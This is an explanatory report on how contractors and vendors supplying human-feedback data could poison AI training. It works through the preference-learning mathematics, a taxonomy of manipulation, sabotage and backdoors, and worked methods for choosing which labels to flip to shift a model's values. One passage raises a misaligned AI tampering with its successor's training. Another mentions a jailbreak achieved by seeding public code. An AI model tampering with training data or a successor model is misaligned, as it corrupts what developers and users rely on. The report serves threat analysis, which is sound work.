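# Data-labeling vendors and contractors as a way to tamper with AI training

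## How human feedback is bought and turned into model behavior

Data-labeling vendors sell human judgment to AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They use annotators, mostly contractors paid by the hour, to compare a chatbot's answers and mark the better one, write high-quality example answers for it to imitate, write criteria for grading it, and test it for harmful behavior. Developers then train on what the annotators submit, so everyone in this chain has some power over the resulting model. Their access is a write path, which lets them change what a model learns from, whereas read access would only let them see it. Deliberately using a write path to plant bad examples is data poisoning.

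The extent of that power depends partly on the mathematics that turns a judgment into a change in the model and partly on how judgments are bought and sold.

### The training steps

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. After this phase, called pretraining, it can continue text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, refuse dangerous requests or stay civil. It learns those habits in post-training, where developers use most of the data they buy.

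Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. An annotator receives a prompt, such as a request to explain a clause in a lease, and writes the answer an ideal assistant would give. The prompt and answer together are called a demonstration. The developer collects many demonstrations and adjusts the model's parameters to make each successive word of the written answers more probable given the prompt. This trains the model on everything the annotator wrote, including turns of phrase and factual mistakes.

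Writing good answers is slow, and most people find it easier to recognize a good answer than to write one, so developers also collect preference comparisons. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. Each label carries very little information, but labels are cheap enough to collect in bulk.

To use them, the developer trains a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, the score. The usual way to connect scores with comparisons is a formula from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a method of ranking things from paired contests:

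Pr(y preferred to z) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(z)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here y and z are the two answers and r is the score. The probability that an annotator prefers y to z depends only on y's score minus z's. It is 50 percent when the scores are equal and approaches 100 percent as y's lead grows. If y scores 2.0 and z scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the reward model predicts that about 82 in 100 annotators would choose y.

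Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable, and each label's push is proportional to the prediction error. If the annotator in this example chose y, the prediction was nearly right, with an error of 0.18, and the label pushes the two scores apart. If the annotator chose z, the error is 0.82, and the label pushes the scores together about four and a half times as strongly. A single label that contradicts the reward model's prediction therefore has more effect than one that confirms it.

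Over many labels, the scores settle where the predicted vote shares match the actual ones. If eight annotators in ten prefer y, the best-fitting gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. If one of those eight had chosen z instead, the gap would fall to about 0.85. The formula uses only the share of votes, so a bored or dishonest vote counts as much as a considered one.

In the next step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. No person needs to read these answers, and there can be far more of them than annotators ever saw, so the reward model has to extrapolate. If annotators tended to prefer longer answers to cooking questions, the reward model may well score longer answers to tax questions higher too, and the language model will gradually write longer answers to both.

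On its own, this process tends to find strange answers that score highly for bad reasons, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned starting point. With that penalty, the optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. Take the gap of 1.5 again and a starting model that was equally likely to give y or z. With β at 1, training would make y about 4.5 times as likely as z. With the same labels and β at 0.5, it would make y about 20 times as likely, so the developer's choice of β determines how strongly the labels affect the model.

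Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published in 2023, skips the reward model. It reads the relation above backwards. If the score of an answer fixes how much more probable the new model makes it, then the change in probability can stand in for the score:

r(y) = β × log(new probability of y / old probability of y) + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the developer can put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Suppose training has doubled the probability of y and halved the probability of z. With β at 1, the implied gap between their scores is ln 2 + ln 2, again about 1.39, and the formula gives an 80 percent chance that an annotator prefers y. If eight in ten annotators chose y, the formula matches their choices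 exactly.

DPO is simpler and cheaper to run than reinforcement learning, but it gives the developer one fewer chance to catch tampering. In reinforcement learning, the developer can test the reward model before using it to train the main model, for instance by looking for topics on which its scores seem odd. With DPO, the developer can inspect only the labels beforehand and the finished model afterwards. On the other hand, DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so it avoids the risk of a faulty reward model scoring millions of new answers. It is hard to tell from the mathematics alone which method makes tampering easier.

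### Who sells the data

One or more firms stand between the developer and the annotator. The vendor signs the contract with the developer and recruits the workers, sometimes through outside agencies or a platform with a different name. Surge AI, for example, distributes its tasks through a site called Data Annotation Tech. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as labor middlemen for companies like OpenAI and Meta. Two names on such a list may belong to the same company.

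Several data-labeling vendors are now valued in the billions of dollars. Mercor, which three nineteen-year-olds founded in 2023 as a recruiting service, raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). That is double its valuation at the start of the year. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) puts Surge AI at $25 billion, a figure from 2025, and Turing at $2.2 billion. Snorkel AI raised $350 million in September at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*).

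Revenue is a better guide than valuation to how much data changes hands. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to a financial document reported on by The Information, a technology news site, and summarized in Chinese by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91 percent came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors.

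The size of the workforce is harder to establish. Foody says Mercor's network has more than five million experts, and Scale AI, another large vendor, has advertised more than 700,000 graduates. Far fewer people work at any one time. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. The millions are better read as the pool a vendor can draw on at short notice, and the tens of thousands as the people who can put data into training on a given day.

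A handful of developers buy most of this data from the same few firms. Mercor's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it lost Meta as a client because of a breach at Mercor (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Mercor also plans an office in Asia and hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients (The Information, *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*).

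### One task, from the instructions to the batch

OpenAI's Project Lily shows how a rating task ordinarily works. Hundreds of contractors read real conversations between users and ChatGPT and judge the chatbot's replies, according to internal documents that the journalist Joseph Cox obtained (*Inside 'Project Lily'*, 2026).

Under a written guide, annotators look for answers that grasp the user's intent and give accurate help in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other material discourages flattery and replies in which ChatGPT presents itself as a person. Every annotator on the project works from such guidance, so a single sentence in it can shift hundreds of people's ratings at once, while one annotator's personal taste affects only their own ratings.

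The annotator then opens a dashboard, picks a task and reads the user's prompt. The dashboard does not show usernames but sometimes shows a summary of the user's earlier conversations. OpenAI filters the text beforehand to remove personal information, and acknowledges that details can slip through. The annotator writes down what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of replies. A developer can split a ranked set of replies into pairs to get preference comparisons, so four ranked replies yield six comparisons.

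The work may then go to a reviewer, who is often another contractor. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) cites a second set of documents showing that some OpenAI projects involve more than ten thousand contractors. One of these documents is a guide for reviewers, and much of it concerns annotators who have a chatbot do their work. Reviewers may not use AI themselves or run AI-detection tools, which the guide calls unreliable. They look for repetitive wording, machine-like punctuation and tasks finished suspiciously fast. The guide tells reviewers, "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI," because annotators who know the signs can hide them. The contractors who spoke to Cox said this use of chatbots was common. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

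When enough tasks have passed review, the vendor sends the batch to the developer, who trains on it and looks at the effect. Annotation often stops in the meantime. The developer may then order more of the same, change the specification, or drop the project or the vendor. The vendor prices the job on an estimate of hours per task, so if a new specification takes longer, the difference comes out of its margin or the annotators' pay and time.

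### From cheap ratings to expert criteria

Simple ratings taught chatbots to produce answers that people liked, which were not necessarily correct. Programming avoided this problem because a computer can run code and check whether it works, so a model can learn by trial and error without a human judge. Few other professions have such tests, so developers have been paying professionals to write them.

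The product is a rubric, a list of criteria for grading a single task. An accountant might write a request for a tax memo, an ideal memo, and then a checklist: three points for applying the right rule, two for noting the filing deadline, five off for an invented citation. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts the memo many times. Another model checks each attempt against the list, and the total serves as the reward. The accountant never sees these attempts. Because a rubric grades every answer the model gives to that prompt, not just two particular answers as a comparison label does, a badly chosen criterion will reward the wrong thing each time.

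Some annotators also write out each step of the reasoning behind an ideal answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Others look for requests that current models fail at, since models still have something to learn from those. Vendors also build simulated workplaces, where somebody again has to decide what counts as success. Foody writes that Mercor this year acquired Deeptune, whose staff had recreated hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practice in.

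Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, describes the change as a move from rote online piecework to white-collar gigs that spread throughout 2026. The recruits include journalists, and Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* likens their work to editing, which means judging whether a text is clear, accurate and well built. The shift also makes the work more expensive to check. Almost anyone can take a minute to recheck which of two emails sounds friendlier, but rechecking a rubric for a tax memo takes another accountant and perhaps an hour.

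### Pay, pressure and secrecy

Malone reports advertised rates of $100 an hour or more for this expert work, Bianet reports $150 or more, and Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports hundreds of dollars an hour for some bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors. But The Star's figures for Mercor work out at roughly $133 per contractor per day, or eighty minutes' work at $100 an hour. Either most contractors earn much less than the advertised rates or they get only an hour or two of work a day, and both are probably true of many.

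The evidence is clearer for lower-paid workers. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 percent were paid for that time. The sample is small, and because a union helped run the survey, it may overrepresent people with grievances. Two findings bear directly on data quality. 87 percent said they regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for, and more than half of those who worked to a time estimate felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

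Better-paid workers face similar pressure. Late in 2025 Mercor closed a project on which, by one worker's account, some 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour. It then invited them to what they described as the same job at $16. A retail specialist on another project saw the target time per task fall from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the software that logged her hours and asked chatbots to help write the prompts. No one involved meant to harm a model, but the developer paid for human expertise and got prompts written partly with chatbots.

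Annotators usually know little about where their work goes. Vendors refer to the customer as "the client" and give projects code names. Contracts forbid workers who learn the customer's identity from telling anyone, even colleagues on the same task. One Mercor agreement allows them to say in public only that they provide expertise in some field "to improve models for a top AI lab". Many guess anyway from the style of the answers or the kind of prompt, and the contractors on Project Lily evidently knew that they were reading ChatGPT conversations. This secrecy hinders an annotator who wants to tamper with a particular developer's model, because they would first have to work out which project is for that developer and then get onto it. It also makes it harder for honest annotators to notice a strange instruction, because they don't know what the client asked for. A project manager at the vendor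 has neither problem, since they know the client, read the specification and decide who gets the tasks.

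## What an outside contractor can write, and how to tell error from tampering

The most obvious way to use a write path is to edit a file of labels, but adding or deleting an item, or rewording the instructions other annotators follow, also counts. A fair test is whether the training data would have been different if the person had acted differently.

Security specialists distinguish the integrity of data, meaning that it is authentic and uncorrupted, from its confidentiality, meaning that it is secret. An attack on an AI supplier can damage either. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency (ASD, 2025) warns of exploits that expose training data and of others that degrade the system.

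An annotator on OpenAI's Project Lily could leak data and tamper with training in a single task. Copying out a user's conversation about a divorce would breach confidentiality without changing the model, while rating the worse reply higher would train the model on a false judgment. Safeguards against one often do little against the other. A nondisclosure agreement, for example, discourages the annotator from publishing the conversation but not from rating the replies dishonestly.

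### What each role can change

Research on poisoned preference data often assumes a fairly weak attacker. In *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, the people who collect the dataset supply the questions and answers, and a malicious annotator can only misrank the answers. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls this arguably the most realistic scenario and contrasts it with a stronger attacker who replaces or inserts whole items.

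Some annotators work through a queue of ready-made comparisons, but contractors doing the newer expert work choose the words that go into training. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows a contractor, given the pseudonym Katya, who joined several hundred others on a Mercor project to write prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. A contributor to The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, worked in a squad of about thirty who searched for public-domain images and thought up prompts that would make a chatbot reason about them.

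| What the person controls | Who usually has this control | What tampering could look like | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label only | An annotator comparing two ready-made answers | Marking the worse answer as better | Someone else chose the topic and the wording |
| The prompt and the label | An annotator who writes prompts and judges the model's answers | Writing many prompts on one topic, or with one phrase in them, and mislabeling the answers | The model still writes the answers |
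| The whole demonstration | An expert who writes the prompt and the ideal answer | Writing out the unwanted behavior in full | Each item takes hours, and a reviewer may read it |
| The red-team prompt and its verdict | An annotator testing for harmful behavior | Marking a harmful answer as safe, or steering clear of a known weakness | The model writes the answer, and a second tester may find the same weakness |
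| The instructions | Developer staff, vendor project managers, team leads | Rewording a rule so that honest annotators all lean one way | Many people read the wording |
| The choice of items to deliver | Vendor reviewers and delivery staff | Holding back labels that point the other way | They can only remove what others made |

Control over the instructions affects the most data and leaves the least trace on any single item, because annotators who follow a bad rule are working honestly. Long instructions also help hide a change, since few annotators would notice if one small rule were different. Fortune's *A.I.’s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023) reports that when the journalist Josh Dzieza signed up to label images for Scale AI, he had to work from 43 pages of directives, including one to label leggings but not tights.

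An annotator's power also depends on their share of the data on a particular subject. One annotator among a thousand produces about 0.1 percent of the labels on a general project, but if the vendor has only four pharmacists who read Uzbek, each produces a quarter of the labels on Uzbek questions about medicines.

Different people may also be able to add training data to the same model at different stages. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, note that developers often get demonstrations and preference data from third parties whose integrity they cannot always verify. Their threat model includes a separate attacker at each stage, neither aware of the other. In their experiments, two such attackers could succeed where each would have failed alone.

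### Six kinds of unwelcome data

Two careful annotators can follow the same guide and choose different answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction to the field, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too wordy. Such disagreement is honest and involves no error. A developer may want to know about it because it shows that the question has no single right answer.

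Careless annotators, who may be tired, rushed or bored, make errors in no consistent direction. In practice, carelessness is hard to distinguish from honest disagreement. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) questions whether annotators' answers reflect genuine preferences, since behavioral scientists have found for sixty years that people readily answer questions on which they have no real view. An annotator may read both replies carefully, have no preference, and pick one because the form requires it.

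Systematic bias pushes errors in one direction without anyone intending it. Annotators may favor long answers, or fluent ones that are wrong. *Alignment Tampering* describes how this can happen even when annotators aren't prejudiced. If a model's biased answers are also its more polished ones, people choose them for the polish, and training reinforces the bias. Collecting more labels averages out careless errors, but it only makes the developer more confident in a biased result.

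In manipulation, unlike bias, the annotator knows that the guide calls for one label and deliberately gives another to move the model toward something they want. Suppose an annotator comparing two summaries of a tax debate gives the higher rating to the one that flatters their own party. The label is the same whether they sincerely find that summary clearer, which is bias, or find the other one clearer and mark it down anyway, which is manipulation.

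Sabotage differs from manipulation in its aim, which is to make the model worse. A saboteur doesn't need the model to favor anything.

A backdoor differs from ordinary sabotage in having a trigger. The model behaves well until a chosen signal, such as a company's name, appears in the input, and then it writes insecure code or stops refusing harmful requests. Someone can also plant a backdoor to serve a particular end, which makes it manipulation with a trigger.

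In this report, poisoning covers manipulation, sabotage and planting backdoors, because all three are deliberate. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on hidden changes to AI systems, instead separate model sabotage, which degrades a model's abilities, from model subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Their subversion category includes "systematic ideological bias", meaning a slant that someone put there on purpose, which this report counts as manipulation.

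### What the labels reveal about intent

Error and tampering are hard to tell apart by looking at a dataset as a whole. Suppose 80 in 100 careful annotators would prefer answer y to answer z, which gives a fitted score gap of 1.39. If 10 in every 100 annotators click at random, the share for y falls to 77 percent and the gap to 1.21. If those 10 instead mark the opposite of what they think, the share falls to 74 percent and the gap to 1.05. Sabotage shifts the share twice as far as carelessness does, but in both cases the developer sees only a somewhat weaker preference for y.

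Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, studied the same two types on a public leaderboard where visitors vote on chatbots' answers. They found that if 10 percent of the votes came from apathetic or adversarial visitors, a model's ranking could shift by up to five places. Either type could distort the ranking, so the distortion alone wasn't enough to tell which was responsible.

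Individual labelers' records are more informative. On comparisons with a clear right answer, someone clicking at random gets about half of them right and cannot reliably do worse. Getting at least 70 out of 100 wrong by chance would happen about once in 25,000 attempts. Someone who does this can evidently tell the answers apart, so either they are reversing their choices on purpose or they have misread the form and think that 1 means worst. Asking them is the quickest way to find out, but a saboteur would also claim to have misread the form.

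Manipulators are harder to spot because they have a strong incentive to be accurate on everything except the subject they are targeting. Errors confined to one subject can also come from an honest annotator with a strong opinion about it.

### Hard cases

An annotator who secretly has a chatbot do the labeling deceives the vendor, but this is not manipulation by the definitions above if they only want to get through the tasks and have no plans for the model. That was the case for one contractor who lost a job this way and told Cox that they "just needed a little boost". The termination letter they shared complained about the "authenticity" of their work. Using a chatbot is still more than ordinary carelessness, because when many annotators consult the same few chatbots, they import the same errors and bias the data systematically. It also defeats overlap, the practice of giving one item to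 several people, because three annotators who all asked the same chatbot have supplied roughly one opinion.

A team lead who reads an ambiguous instruction to suit a personal view is harder to classify. Ambiguous instructions are normal in this work. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes annotators who were told to label clothing and had to wonder about reflections in a mirror and suits of armor. In a text project, the guide might ask for balance on contested topics, and somebody has to decide which topics are contested. If the lead sincerely believes that the client would agree with their reading, the squad's biased labels are an error. If the lead suspects that the client would object and doesn't ask for that reason, the lead is manipulating the data, even if the thirty annotators who apply that reading are honest. An investigator who looked only at the annotators would find nobody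 to blame. Much better evidence would be that the lead never asked the client about the instruction.

A worker using a bought account may produce perfect labels, and none of the six terms applies to those labels. But Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorized modification, and this worker is unauthorized however good the work. The vendor vetted someone else, and its provenance record, the log of who produced each item, now contains a false name. If the labels later turn out to be poisoned, the log will lead to the wrong person.

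Vendors try to prevent this with identity checks and screen monitoring. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe in October 2026 about such practices at Outlier, Scale AI's platform for contractors. Scale AI rejects the allegations, and regulators have not established any wrongdoing.

A vendor that drops awkward items may deliver a biased dataset in which every label is correct. Suppose annotators compare 1,000 pairs of blunt and diplomatic answers and prefer the blunt one 600 times. If the vendor discards half of the 400 pairs in which they preferred the diplomatic answer, the developer receives 800 labels, 75 percent of them for bluntness. A model that fits one score gap to all the pairs would put the preference for bluntness at 1.10 in log-odds, up from 0.41. A vendor might do this without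 caring about bluntness. If its contract rewards agreement among annotators, removing the items on which they split looks like quality control, and the result is systematic bias with a commercial cause. Removing the same items to make the model blunter would be manipulation. In both cases rechecking the delivered labels turns up nothing, so the developer has to ask how many items the vendor collected.

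### Who might tamper, and why

An annotator with a grievance has the simplest motive for tampering. 凤凰网 describes a contractor, Katya, who lost her content marketing work to AI and was then invited to train models to do it. Her first project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money for a rental deposit. But she liked the work, and nothing in her story suggests that she wanted to spoil it. Most aggrieved workers presumably do the job or leave, but vendors hire so many people that even a small minority can be a large number.

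Other annotators may want to promote a political party, a religion or one side in a war, or someone may pay them to favor a product. Banerjee and Aarne leave profit-seekers off their list of main threats because tampering pays badly compared with ransomware and takes considerable skill. That reasoning fits an attacker who first has to break in, but an annotator already has access and needs hardly any skill. A modest bribe might therefore be enough, though it would probably have only a modest effect.

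Banerjee and Aarne put states at the top of their list of possible attackers. An intelligence service has money, patience and strategic reasons to want a rival's models to fail or to favor its interests. It could recruit an annotator, get its own people hired or break into the vendor. It could also disown a freelancer more easily than a hacking operation. Terrorist groups rank lower because Banerjee and Aarne expect them to manage only crude poisoning of public data, though remote labeling work might give these groups slightly more options.

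People at the vendor have fewer obvious reasons to tamper but are much better able to do it. Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives at AI companies can override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. A vendor's senior staff can do the same, and can change a labeling guide or a data delivery without raising suspicion. Their most likely motive is to make poor data look good, which would harm the model only as a side effect.

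An AI system whose goals differ from its developer's could also tamper with the training of its successor. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of the time probably lacked the ability to do this, but expected that to change. Annotators who paste their tasks into a chatbot give it an unapproved way to write training data, and the chatbot may well be an earlier version of the model being trained.

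### Do contractors count as insiders?

Banerjee and Aarne argue that post-training data is more useful to an attacker than pretraining data, but harder to reach. Anyone can try to poison pretraining data by putting text on the public internet. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator did this through public code repositories that DeepSeek R1 was trained on, and users could then get around the model's safety guardrails. Such an attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Post-training data is mostly private, so the attacker needs insider access, but an insider can study the filters and write data that passes them. Banerjee and Aarne add that developers probably vet this data less rigorously, because they expect attacks through the internet and may underestimate the risk from their own people.

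They make an exception for post-training data that comes from the public, such as the thumbs-up ratings users give a chatbot, because outsiders could manipulate those ratings without any access.

Contractors are a much bigger exception. Banerjee and Aarne describe insiders as employees with legitimate access, who know the internal systems and the gaps in monitoring and who risk prosecution. A typical annotator has the legitimate access and little else. They can't see the filters and may not know which company they are working for. Getting in is also easier than "insider access" suggests. For her first Mercor project, Katya had an interview with an AI, a contract, a background check and monitoring software to install. For her second, the induction call was due 45 minutes after she signed the contract. But annotators know so little about the system they would be tampering with that the claim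 that an attack from inside is more likely to work is weaker for them. The argument holds much better for a vendor's project managers and data engineers, who may learn what the developer rejects and why.

Other writers differ on whether to treat contractors as insiders or as part of the supply chain. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, count contractors as insiders only if they have privileged access. MITRE's *Data*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI, treats tampering with an outside labeling service's labels as a supply chain compromise. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, also list "annotation or label tampering" as a supply chain threat. Banerjee and Aarne recommend extra scrutiny for data bought from firms such as Scale AI, but their profile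 of the insider leaves out the people who produce that data.

Annotators seem best described as insiders to the dataset and outsiders to the company. An insider-threat program monitors the developer's own staff and devices, and supplier checks assess the vendor as a firm, so both could miss an individual annotator.

The claim about weaker vetting is plausible, but Banerjee and Aarne offer no measurements for it, and there are reasons to doubt it. They estimate that a frontier model might train on 100 trillion tokens (fragments of words), far more than anyone could read. A set of demonstrations is tiny by comparison, and vendors pay reviewers to read the work. But the reviewers' guide that Cox obtained dwells on signs of chatbot use, and a reviewer looking for those could easily pass a well-written item with a slanted answer.

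### Whether it has happened

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of a labeling contractor deliberately poisoning a commercial model and changing its behavior. Researchers mostly assume that the attacker has access. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a paper on poisoned preferences in image generators, is unusual in openly calling this access "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact".

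The closest thing to a case of tampering is an anonymous contractor's admission to Cox. The contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, said they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, to sabotage the training. By the definitions above, this is a mixture of careless work and sabotage. The account rests on one person's word, and nobody has shown an effect on any model.

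The lack of known cases is only weakly reassuring. Contractors sign secrecy agreements, vendors have no commercial reason to publicize tampering, and a clumsy attempt would look like bad work and end in a quiet dismissal. Perhaps, too, hardly anyone tries, because the reward is so small. The contractor, who mentioned hundreds of other people rating the same kind of material, said, "I'm not sure how much of a difference it actually makes." If there were 300 raters and one reversed every choice, an 80 percent preference would fall to 79.8 percent.

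## How ordinary preference labels shift a model's values

The contractor who told Cox about sabotaging training wasn't sure it made any difference. It probably didn't on questions with a clearly better answer. But careful people disagree on questions that facts alone don't settle, such as how generous welfare should be or how blunt a chatbot should be with a grieving user. A model's values, as the term is used here, are the positions it tends to take on such questions. Annotators often split on them, so a few one-sided labels can create a majority. This tampering needs no hidden trigger, and the resulting lean affects every user in ordinary conversation.

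### Fifty labels in a hundred thousand

Suppose a developer buys 100,000 preference comparisons. In 2,000 of them, the two answers differ in political slant but are otherwise about equally good. Honest annotators split evenly, 1,000 each way, so the reward model learns no political preference. Now suppose a partisan group supplies 100 of those 2,000 labels and always picks the answer on its own side. Half of its labels would have gone that way anyway, so it changes about 50. The favored slant then wins about 1,050 of the 2,000 comparisons, or 52.5 percent.

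Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference rate of 52.5 percent gives a score gap of only ln(0.525/0.475), or about 0.10. Reinforcement learning then scales each answer's probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the penalty weight, so a small β magnifies the gap. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Shigeki Kusaka and colleagues changed one label in every 2,000 and trained with a weight of 0.1 (which they write as τ). At that weight, a gap of 0.10 becomes an exponent of 1.0. A model that used to write each of two answers half the time would now write the favored one about 73 percent of the time, or e (about 2.7) times as often as the other.

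In general, the final odds equal the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/β, if the model starts at 50-50:

| Annotators preferring the favored answer | Model's share with β = 1 | Model's share with β = 0.5 | Model's share with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 52.5% | 55% | 73% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

This calculation holds whether or not the majority is honest. If a vendor's annotators leaned 60 to 40 without intending to tamper, a model trained at β = 0.1 would still pick the majority's preferred answer 98 percent of the time.

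The group's labels have little practical effect when opinion is lopsided. If honest annotators rejected the slant 80 to 20, the same 100 labels would raise its share from 20 to 24 percent. At β = 0.1, the model's chance of writing the slanted answer would rise from about one in a million to about one in a hundred thousand, a difference nobody would notice.

The example also makes several simplifying assumptions. The reward model treats slant as a separate feature and learns nothing about it from the other 98,000 comparisons. All 2,000 pairs have the same score gap. The model being trained chooses between two answers it was equally likely to give, whereas a real model could write any number of answers. Training continues to the mathematical optimum, but developers usually stop well short of it. For labels chosen this way, 73 percent is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

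### Choosing which labels to flip

The group in the example favors its side whenever the two responses differ in slant. Someone who knew more about the data could choose labels more carefully, because the effect of flipping a label is predictable. Each label pushes the reward model's scores in proportion to the prediction error. If the model gives y an 82 percent chance of being preferred, the label y pushes the scores toward y by 0.18, and the label z pushes them toward z by 0.82. Switching the label from y to z therefore changes the push by 0.18 + 0.82 = 1, and this sum is 1 whatever the model predicts.

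Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) proved a matching result for DPO in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, using a simplified model that scores each answer as a weighted sum of its features. Flipping a preference label adds a fixed vector to the training gradient, which depends only on how the two answers' features differ. To produce a particular model, an attacker has to find a set of flips whose vectors add up to the required total.

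Flipping one preference label shifts the model by a limited amount, so the minimum number of flips grows in proportion to the total shift the attacker needs. Some targets are out of reach because no combination of the available shifts adds up to them, and this can be true even of a target close to the original model. Working out whether a target is reachable is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. Yang and colleagues built two approximate methods and tested them on synthetic data and a public dataset of human preferences. In a real neural network, the effect of a flip generally changes as the model trains, so the attacker's calculations would be less exact.

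Kusaka and colleagues get an easier problem by letting their attacker, an annotator who controls only the labels, change part of a label. This makes sense if several annotators judge each pair, since an attacker can then move the preference share from, say, 80 to 60 percent. The reward model describes each answer with n numbers, its features, and scores it with a weighted sum of them. The attack then comes down to this:

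minimize the sum of |ζᵢ|, subject to Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O) and 0 ≤ θ_O + ζ ≤ 1

Here θ_O lists the honest preference share for each comparison, and θ_A lists the shares under a crude attack that already works. The attacker solves for ζ, the change to each honest share. Each row of Φ lists how much the two answers in each comparison differ on one feature. The equation holds because labels affect this reward model only through n totals, one for each feature, so any two sets of labels with the same totals produce the same reward model. The attacker can therefore look for the smallest change to the honest shares that gives the same totals as the crude attack. This is a convex optimization problem, which standard software can solve even when it is very large.

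If slant is the only feature, the attacker does best to flip the labels on the pairs whose answers differ most in slant, since one flip there moves the total as much as several flips on near-identical answers. The same principle holds with thousands of features, and the attacker has more freedom when the comparisons far outnumber the features.

To test this, Kusaka and colleagues took an existing attack that flips 5 percent of labels to make a model's answers longer, and looked for equivalent attacks that needed fewer flips. On a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, they needed 20 to 30 percent fewer flips, depending on the model, and on one of 73,907 they needed 8 to 13 percent fewer. On a dataset of 3,820, where the models had more features than there were comparisons, the method didn't reduce the number of flips. Some of the reductions also weakened the attack. For the smallest model on the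 largest dataset, the attack with fewer flips made answers 27 percent longer than normal, compared with 55 percent for the original attack.

These savings suggest that buying more labels doesn't automatically make a dataset safer. But they depend on an attacker who knows the whole dataset and the features the reward model uses. A data engineer at the vendor fits that description much better than an annotator working through a queue, who knows neither.

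Cruder methods need less knowledge. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who want to promote or demote a chosen target, such as a harmful answer or a competitor's product. One family of attacks in the paper flips the labels on the comparisons that most resemble the target, and an annotator could do something like this by eye. On safety data for a language model, poisoning 0.3 percent of the comparisons gave a success rate of nearly 100 percent. In simulated robots, video games and product recommendations, many attacks needed between 1 and 10 percent, and the results varied a lot between settings.

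An attack succeeds in these tests if the reward model scores the target above other answers drawn at random. This shows less than giving a model a political outlook would. In the safety case, though, Wu and colleagues also found that the poisoned reward model significantly changed the language model trained on it.

### When annotators sincerely disagree

Annotators can shift a model's values without coordinating. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. The participants gave 27,375 ratings, judging each answer on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated the answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27 percent higher on emotional awareness than liberals did,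 and Black participants rated them 44 percent higher on the same quality than White participants did.

Ali and colleagues then trained separate copies of seven small and medium-sized models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives' ratings, and copies trained on White raters' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black raters'. Copies trained on women's ratings were 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's. Training changed only the quality being rated. For instance, training on women's toxicity ratings did not measurably change emotional awareness.

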